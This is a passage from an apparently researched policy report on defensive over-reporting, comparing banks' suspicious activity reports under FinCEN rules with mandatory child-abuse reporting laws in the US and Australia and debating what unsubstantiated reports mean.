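The figures fit the theory but don't prove it. They cover one country for less than a decade, and prosecutions peaked before the Patriot Act and before FinCEN had fined anyone for an unfiled report. They also include only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so they would omit a case in which a bank's report helped to convict a drug dealer of a more serious crime.

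A 2005 warning from FinCEN is more direct evidence of defensive reporting. FinCEN feared that banks increasingly saw filing more reports as "the key to avoiding regulatory and criminal scrutiny", whether or not the transactions were suspicious. FinCEN could see the reports banks filed, and it had little reason to belittle reports it required.

In Italy, however, inspections led banks to file more suspicious transaction reports, especially when the authorities followed up with some kind of intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found this in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* by comparing the change in reporting at banks after an inspection with the change at other banks over the same period (a difference-in-differences analysis).

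This research design is stronger than comparing national trends, and the result shows that pressure on banks doesn't have to produce mostly useless reports. That is consistent with Takáts's model, which also predicts that pressure improves reporting up to a point. Italian banks may not have reached that point. Inspectors who read a bank's files may also teach it what a good report looks like, which a fine for a single missed report does not do.

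### How many reports do investigators use?

American financial institutions have kept filing more SARs. Takáts's figures show fewer than 700,000 in 2004. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports 4.3 million in fiscal year 2022 and 4.8 million in fiscal year 2025. *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), from the accounting and consulting firm Forvis Mazars, gives a lower total of 4.1 million for calendar year 2025, up 8% from the year before. Banks and credit unions filed about 2.2 million of those 4.1 million, and casinos, money transmitters and other businesses filed the rest.

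A rising number of suspicious activity reports (SARs) doesn't prove that banks report too much, because fraud and the number of transactions may have grown too. The total also depends heavily on a few companies. In FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*, ten institutions account for about 45% of all SARs, an average of more than 200,000 each. If one of them lowers the threshold in its monitoring software, the national total can rise.

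Nobody knows what share of these reports proved useful, so we can't tell whether there are too many. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2022 that law enforcement agencies mostly did not record their use of the reports. The finding is GAO's own, but the source cited here is ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022), which quotes it. The journal belongs to the American Bankers Association, a lobby group that wants fewer reporting duties.

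FinCEN reports that 11.7% of the criminal investigations the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened in fiscal year 2025 originated in a filing under the bank reporting laws, and about nine in ten of those began with a suspicious activity report (SAR). These are shares of investigations, so they don't show what share of reports led to one.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the reporting laws, published an estimate of how many IRS investigations began with a report. *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026) estimates that there were only about 275. But most of the 28.7 million reports are automatic notices of cash transactions above $10,000, which involve no suspicion. The 275 figure matches the number of cases that began with a suspicious activity report (SAR), so it is fairer to compare it with the 4.8 million SARs. That gives about one IRS investigation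 for every 17,000 SARs.

The true yield must be higher, since the IRS is only one of many agencies that read the reports. FinCEN's figures for the FBI suggest how much higher. In the 2025 fiscal year, suspects in five FBI programmes, which cover crimes from complex fraud to terrorism, appeared in about 20,000 SARs, or roughly 0.4% of a year's filings. Some reports may be counted twice, and it is unclear how many gave the FBI new information. FinCEN links its reports to 5,957 FBI arrests but doesn't say how many cases began with a report.

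A low yield might be the fault of the police as much as the banks, because these statistics don't distinguish sound reports that nobody opened from worthless ones. GAO concluded in 2020 that law enforcement agencies were not making enough use of SARs, according to BuzzFeed News' *Suspicious Activity Reports Were at the Heart of the FinCEN Files*.

Evidence about banks' motives is therefore more telling than the yield. *FinCEN Relaxes Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements via Four New FAQs*, by the law firm King & Spalding, describes regulators as "inundated" with unnecessary reports, including defensive ones, but gives no figure. The paperwork behind decisions not to file is better evidence. In September 2025, Treasury under secretary John Hurley acknowledged the industry's complaint that it had to keep an "increasingly onerous level of documentation" to justify those decisions, as quoted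 in Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*.

If clearing a customer takes more work than reporting one, a false alarm saves the bank money, so F is below zero. Reporting is then the cheapest choice however weak the suspicion, and banks would over-report even if fines for misses were modest.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In their joint guidance of October 2025, FinCEN and the other regulators said that a bank need not document a decision not to file a report, and that a short note would usually be enough if it chose to. They also said that a cash transaction close to $10,000 is not by itself a reason to report a customer. Deliberately splitting deposits to stay below $10,000 is an offence, but a shopkeeper who deposits $9,800 may simply have taken that much that week.

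A rule that FinCEN (2026) proposed in April would reduce the penalties for misses. Once a bank had set up a proper programme, regulators would generally take serious action only over "significant or systemic failures" in running it. The proposal accepts that a bank cannot detect and report every illicit transaction, in a passage quoted in JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. It also cites Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's criticism of a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation" among supervisors.

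The guidance makes not reporting less burdensome, and the proposed rule lowers M in the formula, so both should raise the threshold at which a bank reports. Neither charges the bank for a false alarm, as Takáts's fee would. The consultancy K2 Integrity points out that the proposed rule also leaves the SAR requirements themselves unchanged and doesn't require investigators to tell banks more about which reports they use. Banks can't easily improve their software without knowing which of their reports were useful.

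The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July, but all of these were still proposals in late October 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly (2026 Q3)* (2026). FinCEN still imposes large penalties. They totalled more than $1.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, and in August 2026 it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations. A compliance officer who reads about such fines may well keep filing, even if regulators promise to forgive isolated misses.

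Two bills in Congress would cut the number of reports more crudely, by raising certain SAR thresholds, including one from $5,000 to $10,000. ABA Banking Journal (2025) reports that the American Bankers Association and 52 state bankers' associations support both bills. The House version passed its committee 30 to 24 in January 2026, according to ICBA (2026), the lobby group for community banks. The change would free banks from filing some correct reports as well as false alarms, because it selects transactions by size rather than by how suspicious they are.

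Customers can do little to penalize a bank for false alarms, because the law forbids the bank to reveal that it has filed a SAR, and people can't dispute a report they don't know about. In September 2026 regulators clarified that a bank may discuss the underlying facts, for example by telling a customer that it closed an account over suspected fraud. That helps customers whose accounts the bank restricts, but people who were reported and noticed nothing still won't know about the report.

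It is too early to tell whether the reforms have reduced reporting. The 2025 fiscal year ended on 30 September, nine days before the regulators issued their guidance, so FinCEN's total of 4.8 million reports for that year reflects the old incentives.

### The later value of an unread report

Takáts treats a report as a tip that investigators either follow up or ignore, but investigators also use reports as an archive. In nearly 80% of the IRS's criminal investigations in the 2025 fiscal year, the main suspect was associated with a SAR, although only about a tenth began with one. In Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*, Guy Ficco, the head of the IRS's investigators, calls bank filings "puzzle pieces" for building cases.

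FinCEN can also find patterns that no single bank could see. In September 2026 it published an analysis of 33,904 reports from the previous three years, which described about $12.7 billion in suspected cryptocurrency investment scams. Many of those reports may have seemed unimportant when they arrived. Extra reports also do less harm when officers search a database than when they read each report as it arrives, because an officer who searches for a suspect's name never sees the millions of reports about other people.

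This is a good reason not to count every report that doesn't lead to an immediate investigation as a false alarm. But finding a suspect in the archive doesn't show that the report mattered. Anthony says a former FinCEN director asked what the FBI did with the data and learned that it was a good source of verified names and addresses. He argues that police who already have a suspect could get the same records with a warrant.

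Some extra records are never used. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) examined the automatic reports of large cash transactions. Institutions filed roughly 167 million of them in ten years. GAO concluded that FinCEN could reduce the number of unused reports, for instance by raising the $10,000 threshold, without making the reports less useful to investigators. These reports don't involve suspicion, so the conclusion may not hold for SARs, but both are stored in the same kind of searchable archive.

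The archive argument is even weaker for threats of violence in chatbot conversations. A laundering case can take years, so an old payment record may be as useful as a new one. But a warning that somebody plans to attack a school next week loses most of its value if no officer reads it before then. It might still help if a second warning about the same person arrived later, but the police would need to have kept files on a great many people who never meant any harm.

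## What happened when reporting child abuse became compulsory?

Laws that require people to report suspected child abuse have usually led to many more reports. Some have also helped agencies find many more abused children, although investigators tend to substantiate a smaller share of the reports. The clearest gains came in Western Australia, which created its first reporting duty. Pennsylvania widened an existing duty and raised the penalties, but its extra reports brought much smaller gains.

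It is harder to tell how much of this the penalties caused, because lawmakers have nearly always introduced them alongside training, publicity or a new definition of abuse.

### Sixty years of American reports

In 1962 the paediatrician C. Henry Kempe described "the battered-child syndrome" and warned that violence against children often went unreported. Every American state passed a reporting law within four years, according to an investigation by ProPublica and NBC News. The first laws applied only to doctors and only to serious injuries. States later added teachers, social workers and many others, and extended the duty to sexual abuse, emotional abuse and neglect.

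Besharov and Laumann (1996), in *Child Abuse Reporting*, count about 150,000 reports in 1963 and about three million in 1993. They attribute most of the increase to the reporting laws and accompanying media campaigns, though they think drug abuse and poverty probably also made abuse somewhat more common. The share of reports that investigators dismissed as unfounded rose from about 45% in 1974 to between 60% and 65%. Lowering a classifier's threshold similarly produces more flags, but a larger share of them are mistaken.

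The extra reports may still have saved lives. Besharov and Laumann estimate that deaths from abuse and neglect fell from between 3,000 and 5,000 a year to about 1,100 over twenty years. In New York State, they fell from about 200 to fewer than 100 within five years of a comprehensive reporting law. That law also created specialist investigators, so the duty to report can't account for the whole decline. The wide range in the national estimate shows how poor the early figures were.

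Many cases also still went unreported. In 1986 the research firm Westat asked professionals in a sample of counties about children they had seen with signs of maltreatment, then checked the answers against the files of the local agencies. The agencies had no report for 56% of these children. The professionals had reported more than 85% of the cases of fatal or serious physical abuse and 72% of the sexual abuse cases, but only 15% of the educational neglect cases. After two decades of legal duties, they were still judging for themselves which cases were serious enough to report, unlike the bank in Takáts's model that reports every transaction.

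The newest federal figures cover the year to September 2024. Child Welfare Monitor, a blog sceptical of recent efforts to scale back child protection, analyses them in *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026). Agencies received an estimated 4.365 million allegations, accepted 47.1% of them (just over two million) for a response, and identified 532,228 victims.

Of the children whose cases the agencies took up, 15.8% had a substantiated finding. This understates how often the reports were sound, because the total includes the 13.9% who received an "alternative response", in which a caseworker offers help without ruling on whether abuse took place, and the 11.8% about whom nobody had alleged anything, such as siblings of the child in the report. Among children for whom investigators reached a verdict, the substantiated share was about 22%. A national survey in 1993 put it at about 34%, but it counted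 reports rather than children, so the two figures give only a rough idea of the decline.

Agencies have responded to the volume of allegations by accepting a smaller share of them. They accepted 57.6% in 2017 and ten percentage points less in 2024. Some states attribute the decline in their own acceptance rates to central call centres and structured screening tools. In effect, agencies now apply a second threshold after the reporters' low one, much as OpenAI's staff review what its classifiers flag. This spares many families an investigation, but agencies still have to assess more than four million allegations a year.

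The national trend is weak evidence of whether reporting laws work. Finkelhor and Saito (2026), in *Updated Trends in Child Maltreatment, 2024*, note that reports have increased while substantiated cases have declined. The rate of substantiated victims fell from 9.2 per 1,000 children in 2018 to 7.2 in 2024. Abuse may have become rarer, but some states have also made cases harder to substantiate. Texas narrowed its definition of neglect, and New York replaced "some credible evidence" with the stricter test of "a fair preponderance of the evidence".

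The pandemic gives a better idea of how useful the average report is. When schools closed, teachers stopped seeing their pupils. Baron, Goldstein and Wallace (2020), cited in the National Children's Advocacy Center's *Mandatory Reporting of Child Maltreatment* (2024), estimated that Florida received about 15,000 (27%) fewer allegations than expected in March and April 2020. If most of the missing reports had been baseless, the substantiated share of the remaining ones should have jumped. Nationally, that share rose only from 16.7% in 2019 to 17.8% in 2021. The missing reports were therefore probably not much weaker than the average report, unless the pandemic itself changed how much abuse occurred or how investigators decided cases.

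### Comparing states with different laws

Every American state has some duty to report child abuse, so researchers can compare only broader laws with narrower ones. In 18 states, every adult is a mandated reporter. *Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse* (Ho, Gross and Bettencourt, 2017) compared those states with the rest, using records of 204,414 children in physical-abuse reports from 2013.

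The two groups had similar rates of reports and of confirmed reports. But in states with a universal duty, a larger share of reports came from outside the relevant professions, and investigators were significantly less likely to confirm each report. This gap in confirmation was almost twice as large for reports from the general public as for reports from professionals. In *Preventing Child Abuse*, the physician and historian Mical Raz adds that some professional groups made fewer reports where everybody had the duty. A universal duty may therefore change who makes reports more than it changes the number of reports.

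The study does not establish that universal duties lead to more unfounded reports, although ProPublica cites it as evidence that they do. The total rate of reports did not differ, and a comparison from a single year can't show what a law changed. States also define and count abuse very differently. In 2024, agencies found 1.2 victims per 1,000 children in New Jersey and 15.4 in Maine, a gap too large to reflect differences in actual abuse alone.

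*Mandated Reporting Policies Do Not Promote More Accurate Reporting of Suspected Neglect* (2024), from the research organisation Child Trends, used federal data from 2019 and found no overall link between whether reports were substantiated and three policies: universal duties to report, anonymous reporting and compulsory training. In *Examining Mandated Reporting Policies and Reports Rates and Likelihood of Substantiation* (2025), the same researchers, Rosenberg, Williams and colleagues, found no direct link between the penalties for failing to report, or their severity, and the number of reports or the chance of substantiation.

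This is the most direct statistical test of penalties, and it counts against the idea that harsher ones cause a large increase in weak reports. But it is not a strong test, because the data contain millions of reports but only about fifty sets of laws, so it could easily miss a moderate effect. Prosecutions may also be so rare that reporters neither know nor care whether their state's maximum penalty is a fine or a prison sentence.

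Rosenberg and colleagues found differences by type of maltreatment. In states with universal duties or anonymous reporting, investigators were less likely to substantiate reports of neglect alone than other reports. This makes sense, because neglect can be hard to distinguish from poverty. For states with compulsory training, the two analyses contradict each other. The 2024 brief found that reports of neglect alone were less likely to be substantiated than other reports, while the 2025 study found that they were more likely to be. The team also tested for differences by race but describes findings only for type of maltreatment.

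*Examining the evidence* (2013) can also seem to favour legal duties to report. It followed 59,413 Californian children born in 2002 whose families were investigated before the children turned five. Investigators were 2.5 times as likely to substantiate a report from a mandated reporter as one from anybody else, after adjustment for the characteristics of the child and family. For physical abuse, they were 6.3 times as likely to substantiate a report from the police.

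However, the study compares different reporters rather than different laws. States require doctors and police officers to report because they see injuries and know what to look for, and these professionals would presumably make good reports without a duty. Report quality also varies greatly among mandated reporters. In California, reports from the police, doctors and public agencies did better than those from other professionals under the same duty. King and Scott (2014) found a similar gap in 7,725 Canadian cases, where investigators failed to substantiate 45.3% of reports from educators and 28.4% of those from other professionals. What a reporter can see of a family seems to greatly affect the quality of the report, whatever the penalty for not reporting.

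### Pennsylvania after the Sandusky case

Changes in the law are better tests because researchers can compare a state with its own past. In 2012 a jury convicted Jerry Sandusky, a former assistant football coach at Penn State University, of sexually abusing boys over 15 years. Several university officials had known of allegations since 1998. Pennsylvania responded in 2014 with laws that broadened the definition of abuse and made almost every adult who works or volunteers with children a mandated reporter. The laws also raised the penalties for failing to report, which now reach ten years in prison.

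ProPublica and NBC News used federal data to compare the five years before the change with the five years after it. Agencies investigated nearly 200,000 children in the later period, 72% more than in the earlier one. They investigated roughly 84,000 more children and substantiated abuse or serious neglect for about 6,000 more, or one for every 14 additional children investigated. Investigators dismissed the allegations concerning nine in ten children.

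The return was worst for sexual abuse, which had prompted the reforms.

| Suspected sexual abuse in Pennsylvania | 2010–2014 | 2015–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Children investigated | 29,766 | 42,366 |
| Substantiated victims | 10,410 | 10,399 |
| Share substantiated | 35% | 25% |

The 12,600 extra investigations did not increase the number of victims found. The reforms may have helped, with a fall in actual abuse hiding the benefit, since substantiated abuse was declining nationally. ProPublica had no comparison state to check this against. The scandal also broke in the middle of the earlier period, so publicity may have raised reporting before the law changed.

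Part of the 72% increase may come from cases being reclassified. Pennsylvania sends less serious neglect to a separate service, whose cases do not appear in the federal data. In 2024 that service received 176,496 reports, compared with 41,070 for the service that investigates abuse. The 2014 package broadened the definition of abusive neglect from a failure that endangers a child's "life or development" to one that "threatens a child's well-being". Some families that the separate service would previously have handled were probably investigated for abuse instead, and investigations of medical neglect nearly quadrupled.

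Todd Stephens, a Republican legislator who helped to lead the reforms, defends them by pointing to the 6,000 extra children. Whether those children justify the other investigations depends on what an investigation does to a family. Caseworkers may question the child, inspect the home and sometimes take children away. David Oh, a Philadelphia councillor, took his son to hospital after the boy broke his collarbone practising martial arts. A hospital social worker told Oh she had to report it, and the agency eventually ruled the report unfounded. Teachers' reports were especially weak. Investigators dismissed the allegations for 24 of every 25 children whom educators reported between 2015 and 2019.

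### Western Australia's new duty

Western Australia had no mandatory reporting of child abuse until 1 January 2009. Since then, doctors, nurses, midwives, teachers and police officers have had to make a report if they believe on reasonable grounds that someone has sexually abused a child. *Comparing Reports of Child Sexual and Physical Abuse* (2020) summarises a 2016 study by Mathews and colleagues that compared the years before and after the change. Average yearly reports from these professions rose to 3.7 times their earlier level, while investigations tripled and substantiated investigations doubled.

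For every 100 reports before the law, there were 370 after it. The 270 extra reports led to about as many substantiated cases as the original 100, so each extra report was a little over a third as likely as an earlier one to be substantiated. A lower substantiation rate is the usual trade-off for more reports, but here the agencies found about twice as many abused children, which is a large gain even allowing for the doubts about substantiation as a measure.

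Pennsylvania and Western Australia probably had different results because Pennsylvania had already required teachers and doctors to report for decades. Its 2014 package therefore mainly reached people who knew less about abuse, or cases that experienced reporters had thought too weak. In Western Australia, the people best placed to notice sexual abuse were required to report it for the first time. Takáts predicted a similar pattern for banks, in which pressure improves reporting at first and then stops helping.

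The 2020 study also shows that publicity can increase reports. It counted every child in a report, regardless of who made the report. The rate of children in reports of sexual abuse rose from about 310 per 100,000 in 2006–2008 to about 540 in 2009–2010 and 630 in 2011–2012. Western Australia had no duty to report physical abuse, yet the rate for physical abuse also rose, from about 350 to 485 in 2009, before falling to between 380 and 400. The researchers think the new law briefly made people more alert to all kinds of abuse. The lasting rise in reports of sexual abuse is therefore more likely to reflect the duty itself, or the training that came with it.

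Victoria's figures complicate this conclusion. The state had required such reports since 1993, and its rate stayed at about 335 per 100,000 until 2009. The rate then climbed to 580 in 2012, with no change in the law, while government inquiries into child abuse received heavy news coverage. So publicity alone can raise reporting by more than 70%. Publicity can't easily explain the first jump in Western Australia, which came a year before Victoria's, but it may explain part of the later increase there.

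Two other Australian studies found even more favorable results for reporting duties. In 2014 Mathews compared two similar jurisdictions, only one of which had a duty to report sexual abuse. The one with the duty received twice as many reports and identified 4.73 times as many sexually abused children, so its reports were also more precise. This is weaker evidence than a study of a law change in one place would provide, because the two agencies may have investigated differently. A 20-year study of Victoria found that reports rose for two years after the duty began and then stayed stable for twelve, so a duty to report doesn't necessarily make reports rise indefinitely.

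None of this isolates the effect of penalties. Western Australia trained its professionals and encouraged them to report before the duty began, and no group received the training without the duty. The results support combining a narrow duty, a short list of reporters and proper preparation.

### Attempts to reduce the number of reports

New South Wales had the opposite problem. After an inquiry led by Justice Wood raised concerns about the number of weak reports, the state changed its legal threshold from "risk of harm" to "risk of significant harm" on 24 January 2010 (NSW Department of Family and Community Services, *Legislation factsheet*). The change was meant to let the agency concentrate on the children most at risk, according to the NSW Ombudsman's *Review of the NSW Child Protection System* (2014).

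The change was part of a five-year programme that cost A$750 million. Professionals got an online guide to help them decide whether to call the state's helpline. Special units in large public services began advising staff, and new services took on families whose problems fell below the threshold.

*Keep Them Safe Outcomes Evaluation* (Cassells, Cortis and colleagues, 2014) found an immediate drop in reports of children who met the legal test. Some of that drop was automatic, because the test had become stricter. The number then stayed fairly stable, with small increases in the last two years. Calls so weak that they needed no response rose substantially, although the inquiry had wanted to divert these calls elsewhere.

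Many professionals kept their old habits. Some called the helpline even after the guide advised against it. Others reported the same child several times in the hope that the agency would eventually act. People who made few reports were less likely to use the guide. The agency told reporters little about what happened to their reports, so they had no good way to learn what the new threshold was.

Higher spending on prevention and early help may also have reduced reports. Cassells and colleagues estimate that an extra A$100 per person was associated with about eight fewer reports of significant harm per 1,000 children. It is therefore difficult to attribute even the fall in reports to the legal threshold alone.

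Texas and Arkansas banned anonymous reports shortly before the 2024 federal fiscal year began. Allegations fell by about 6% in Texas and 10% in Arkansas, according to the blog Child Welfare Monitor, but its figures do not show how many of the missing reports concerned children in danger. The blog cites research suggesting that anonymous reports have saved lives, so it is too early to count the whole reduction as a gain.

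### Did the extra reports hide serious cases?

Weak reports do the most damage if they delay help for children in danger. The best measurement of such a delay comes from Pennsylvania. In early 2015, shortly after the new duties took effect, state officials estimated that four in ten callers to the child abuse hotline hung up after waiting too long. County officials had warned that the reforms would strain their workers, but lawmakers had provided no extra money. The state later hired more staff and improved the call centre's technology. Nobody knows how many of the abandoned calls concerned a child in serious danger, or how many of the callers tried again.

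The evidence on deaths is much less clear. Abuse killed or nearly killed 96 Pennsylvania children in 2014 and 194 in 2021. Rachel Berger, a paediatrician on the task force that led to the reforms, told legislators in 2020 that the reforms might have made children less safe by diverting resources from real cases. State officials reply that they had begun to document severe cases more carefully, and that the fentanyl epidemic strained the system from 2017. Either could account for much of the increase, so the figures don't show that overload caused deaths.

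Older figures from New York City may show a similar problem. According to Besharov and Laumann, reports to the city's agency rose 30%, from 40,217 in 1989 to 52,472 in 1993, while substantiated cases fell from 14,026 to 8,326. Extra weak reports can reduce the share of reports that are substantiated just by adding to the total, but they can reduce the number of substantiated cases only if they take up time that investigators would have spent on sound reports. Such overload would explain the fall, but so would tighter budgets, stricter standards of proof or a real decline in abuse.

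The same paper reports that 42% of the 1,149 children who died of maltreatment in 1993 were already known to the authorities. A baby named Jeffrey Harden died in New York in 1992 after four caseworkers had handled his family's case. One of them said he had too many cases to make even the monthly visits. Harden's death shows the harm an excessive caseload can do, but the 42% figure is ambiguous because it also means that reporters had often identified the right families. To blame weak reports for such deaths, a researcher would need to show that investigators missed more of these children when they received more reports.

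In New South Wales, the agency could not respond to most of the reports that met its own standard. Cassells and colleagues found that 60% of Aboriginal children and 75% of other children at risk of significant harm did not see a caseworker, although the chance of seeing one had improved during the programme, particularly for children under six. Almost 20 years after the inquiry, the NSW Ombudsman's *No capacity to allocate* found that the agency still closed more than two thirds of such reports each year because it had nobody to take them, and that its performance was not improving. Raising the threshold evidently wasn't enough to fix the shortage of caseworkers.

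The researchers who studied Western Australia and Victoria were less worried about the number of reports. Even in the peak year, only one Western Australian child in 156 was the subject of a sexual-abuse report, equivalent to two or three pupils a year in a school of 400. They concluded that agencies could sustain this. But they counted only incoming reports, and acknowledge that they did not examine the work of investigating them.

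Researchers should be able to get better evidence in the United States. The federal report *Child Maltreatment 2023* (Children's Bureau, 2025) covers agencies' response times and staff caseloads. Researchers could test whether these worsen more in states that widen their reporting duty than in states that don't. Raz has called for large before-and-after studies of this kind.

### Penalties, training and publicity

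The most direct evidence of defensive reporting comes from Pennsylvania's hotline workers. Haven Evans, who worked there in 2015, told ProPublica that many callers admitted they were reporting because of the new law and its higher penalties. They wanted, in her words, to "cover their butt". Prosecutions were rare, but child welfare officials believed that the threat of prosecution made professionals report more. Philadelphia's child welfare commissioner also heard from educators who felt unable to help struggling families themselves because they feared criminal charges if they did not call the hotline.

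These accounts show that penalties caused some bad reports, though not how many. The sociologist Kelley Fong interviewed other professionals who had reported parents, and nearly all said they had wanted to get help for the family. People may prefer to describe their motives that way, but a teacher can easily both believe that a report will help and feel safer for having made it.

Professionals in New South Wales described self-protection that doesn't depend on the threat of prosecution. Some reported children below the threshold because they were anxious and wanted a record that they had acted, in case the child later came to harm. Others reported because they were too busy to support the family themselves or doubted they had the skills. Lower penalties would do little to reduce workloads or improve skills, and perhaps not much to ease the fear of blame.

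The law may also influence doctors less than legislators assume. *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians* (Berthold, Clemens and colleagues, 2022) compared paediatricians in the United States, where reporting is compulsory, with paediatricians in Germany, where it is not. It concluded that inconsistencies in a doctor's judgement influence reporting more than legislation does. A survey can't fully reproduce the pressure of a real case, but the finding is consistent with the weak statistical link between penalties and reports in the American data.

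Besharov and Laumann observe that American child protection laws protect anyone who reports in good faith, but not a professional who decides in good faith that a report isn't warranted. Legal immunity is similarly one-sided for companies that report abuse images. The standard for reporting child abuse is also vague. Benjamin Levi, a paediatrician who designs courses for mandated reporters, says most training never clearly explains the "reasonable suspicion" that should prompt a report. Craswell and Calfee thought this kind of uncertainty could make people over-cautious.

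Better training might help. In a randomised trial in Maine (Humphreys and colleagues, 2021), 1,094 childcare workers completed either standard training or an online course called iLookOut. Both groups learned a good deal, but the iLookOut group learned more. The trial measured only knowledge and attitudes, so it does not show whether the course led to fewer baseless reports or fewer abused children being missed.

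To isolate the effect of penalties, researchers would need a state that raised them without changing the definition of abuse, the list of people required to report it, or their training. Pennsylvania may have come close in 2019, when it made failing to report a felony in more circumstances. But the pandemic closed schools within months, which prevented a clean comparison.

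## Does an unsubstantiated report mean a false alarm?

Investigators call a report unsubstantiated when it does not meet their state's test for a finding of maltreatment. Some of these reports are false alarms, but others concern children who were maltreated. Pennsylvania's low substantiation rate therefore can't show how often reporters there were wrong.

### How a report ends up unsubstantiated

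States define "unsubstantiated" differently, so an unsubstantiated report is not necessarily a false alarm. The federal *National Study of Child Protective Services Systems and Reform Efforts* found that the term meant insufficient evidence in 23 states. In 26, it meant that there was no evidence of maltreatment, or that the caseworker was reasonably sure none had occurred.

The social work researcher Brett Drake separates how badly someone harmed the child from how strong the evidence is, which a single verdict combines. *Opportunities for prevention*, an Australian study of youth offending, uses his model to explain why unsubstantiated cases vary. A baby may have a broken arm that her parents blame on a fall, and nobody can prove otherwise. A caseworker may have excellent evidence that a seven-year-old spends his evenings alone, but the law may not count that as neglect. Other reports describe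 warning signs in a family where no maltreatment has happened yet.

Some places let investigators classify maltreatment as "suspected" when they can't substantiate it but still think it may have happened. Trocmé, Knoke and colleagues (2009) describe such a system in *Differentiating between substantiated, suspected, and unsubstantiated maltreatment in Canada*. Without that category, a caseworker who is still worried about a child but can't prove maltreatment has to record the case as unsubstantiated, just as she would if a neighbour had invented the allegation.

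Many American states let the agency offer a family help instead of ruling on the report, an approach that Keo (2023) calls differential response in *Reforming Child Protection Services*. A report handled this way can never be substantiated, however sound it is.

These ambiguities could greatly change estimates of how often reporters are right. If a quarter of the 78% of American children whose cases investigators ruled unsubstantiated in 2024 had in fact suffered maltreatment, the reporters would have been right about roughly 42% of the children, not 22%. Nobody knows the true fraction. Substantiated findings can be wrong too, especially where a caseworker needs only "some credible evidence".

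### The effect of the legal standard and the local agency

In *The Standard of Proof in the Substantiation of Child Abuse and Neglect*, Kahn, Gupta-Kagan and Hansen (2017) analysed 7.9 million reports from 2000 to 2012, including reports from five states that raised their standard of proof during those years. A higher standard reduced the odds of substantiation by 14% on average. Investigators who had substantiated 25 of every 100 reports would substantiate about 22 under the higher standard. When the researchers examined states separately with a different statistical method, the reduction was only 1% to 5%.

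The effect was concentrated in allegations that are hard to prove, and the stricter standard made no difference where proof was easier to find. After the standard rose, agencies also provided nearly 30% more services other than foster care, such as help with housing, so an unsubstantiated report can still lead to help for a family.

Several of the five states changed other parts of their child protection systems at the same time, so Kahn and colleagues highlight Missouri, which raised its standard after a highly publicised death of a child in foster care. Nationally, each additional death in foster care was associated with an 80% increase in the odds that a state would raise its standard. Lawmakers seem to respond to whichever error the public has just seen. They worry about removing children needlessly after a death in foster care, but the Sandusky case made Pennsylvania's legislators worry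 about missing abuse.

Whether a report is substantiated also depends on local practice. Font and Maguire-Jack (2021), in *The Organizational Context of Substantiation in Child Protective Services Cases*, found that standards of evidence, alternatives to investigation and caseworkers' workloads all helped predict a county's substantiation rate. These factors had more influence in cases of neglect and physical abuse than in cases of sexual abuse. A fall in the substantiation rate after a new reporting law could therefore come partly from overworked caseworkers.

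In *Contact with Child Protective Services is pervasive but unequally distributed* (2021), Edwards, Wakefield and colleagues estimated children's chances of contact with these agencies before age 18 in the 20 most populous American counties. A child in Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, was 9.8 times as likely to have a confirmed case as a child in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. The risk of being investigated varied much less. It was at least 16% in every county and highest in Wayne County, at just over 44%. An investigated child in Wayne County was therefore at least three times as likely to have a confirmed case as one in King County. The families may differ, but reporters in Detroit are unlikely to be three times as accurate as reporters in Seattle.

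State policy probably explains only part of this variation. In *State Child Maltreatment Policies and Disparities in Substantiation*, LaBrenz, Kim and colleagues (2022) attribute about 17% of the variance in substantiation to differences between states. The rest is variation within states, among counties, caseworkers and families.

### Melton's attack on mandated reporting

In the title of a 2005 article, the psychologist Gary Melton called mandated reporting "a policy without reason". He argued that the duty to report had turned child protection agencies into investigators with little help to offer the families they investigated. If he was right, even an accurate report might do a child little good.

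Drake and Jonson-Reid (2007) replied in the same journal that the data did not support his argument. A press release from their university, Washington University in St. Louis, summarises the reply (*Scathing critiques of mandated reporting laws*, 2007). Drake and Jonson-Reid estimated that agencies spend 5% to 10% of their resources, and certainly no more than 20%, on receiving and investigating reports, which is far less than they spend on foster care. They also cited federal reports showing that agencies frequently provide services after an investigation, and studies in which two thirds to three quarters of clients were satisfied with how the agency treated them.

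The spending figures contradict the claim that investigations consume the budget, but they don't show that agencies have enough investigators. An agency can spend 90% of its money on foster care and still leave callers waiting on its hotline, as Pennsylvania did in 2015. The satisfaction figures are surprisingly high, though some parents may hesitate to criticise an agency that could take their children.

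Melton's argument also seems weaker for some kinds of abuse than for others. In *Can reliance be placed on a report used by academics and others*, Mandate Now, a British group that campaigns for compulsory reporting, agrees with much of his article but considers it irrelevant to sexual abuse, particularly in schools and other institutions. Western Australia's experience supports that distinction, because its reporting duty covered only sexual abuse and substantiated investigations doubled.

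A newer legal critique, *The Runaway Train of Mandated Reporting*, makes a case similar to Melton's with larger numbers. It puts the substantiation rate for abuse at 3.5%, or 240,000 of the seven million children in a year's calls, and describes another 2.5 million children as "unnecessarily" investigated. The 3.5% leaves out an estimated 360,000 victims of neglect, and its denominator includes millions of children whom nobody investigated. Investigators found that about 19% of the children they investigated were victims of abuse or neglect. Calling the other investigations unnecessary assumes that every unsubstantiated report was a false alarm.

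### What later happened to the children

Several studies have found little difference in how children fare after substantiated and unsubstantiated reports. If unsubstantiated reports were mostly baseless, the children in them should fare better.

Hussey, Marshall and colleagues (2005), in *Defining maltreatment according to substantiation*, followed 806 children at four American sites. They compared children who had substantiated reports between the ages of four and eight with those who had unsubstantiated reports, using ten measures of behaviour and development. The two groups did not differ significantly on any measure, before or after adjusting for the children's earlier functioning and family background.

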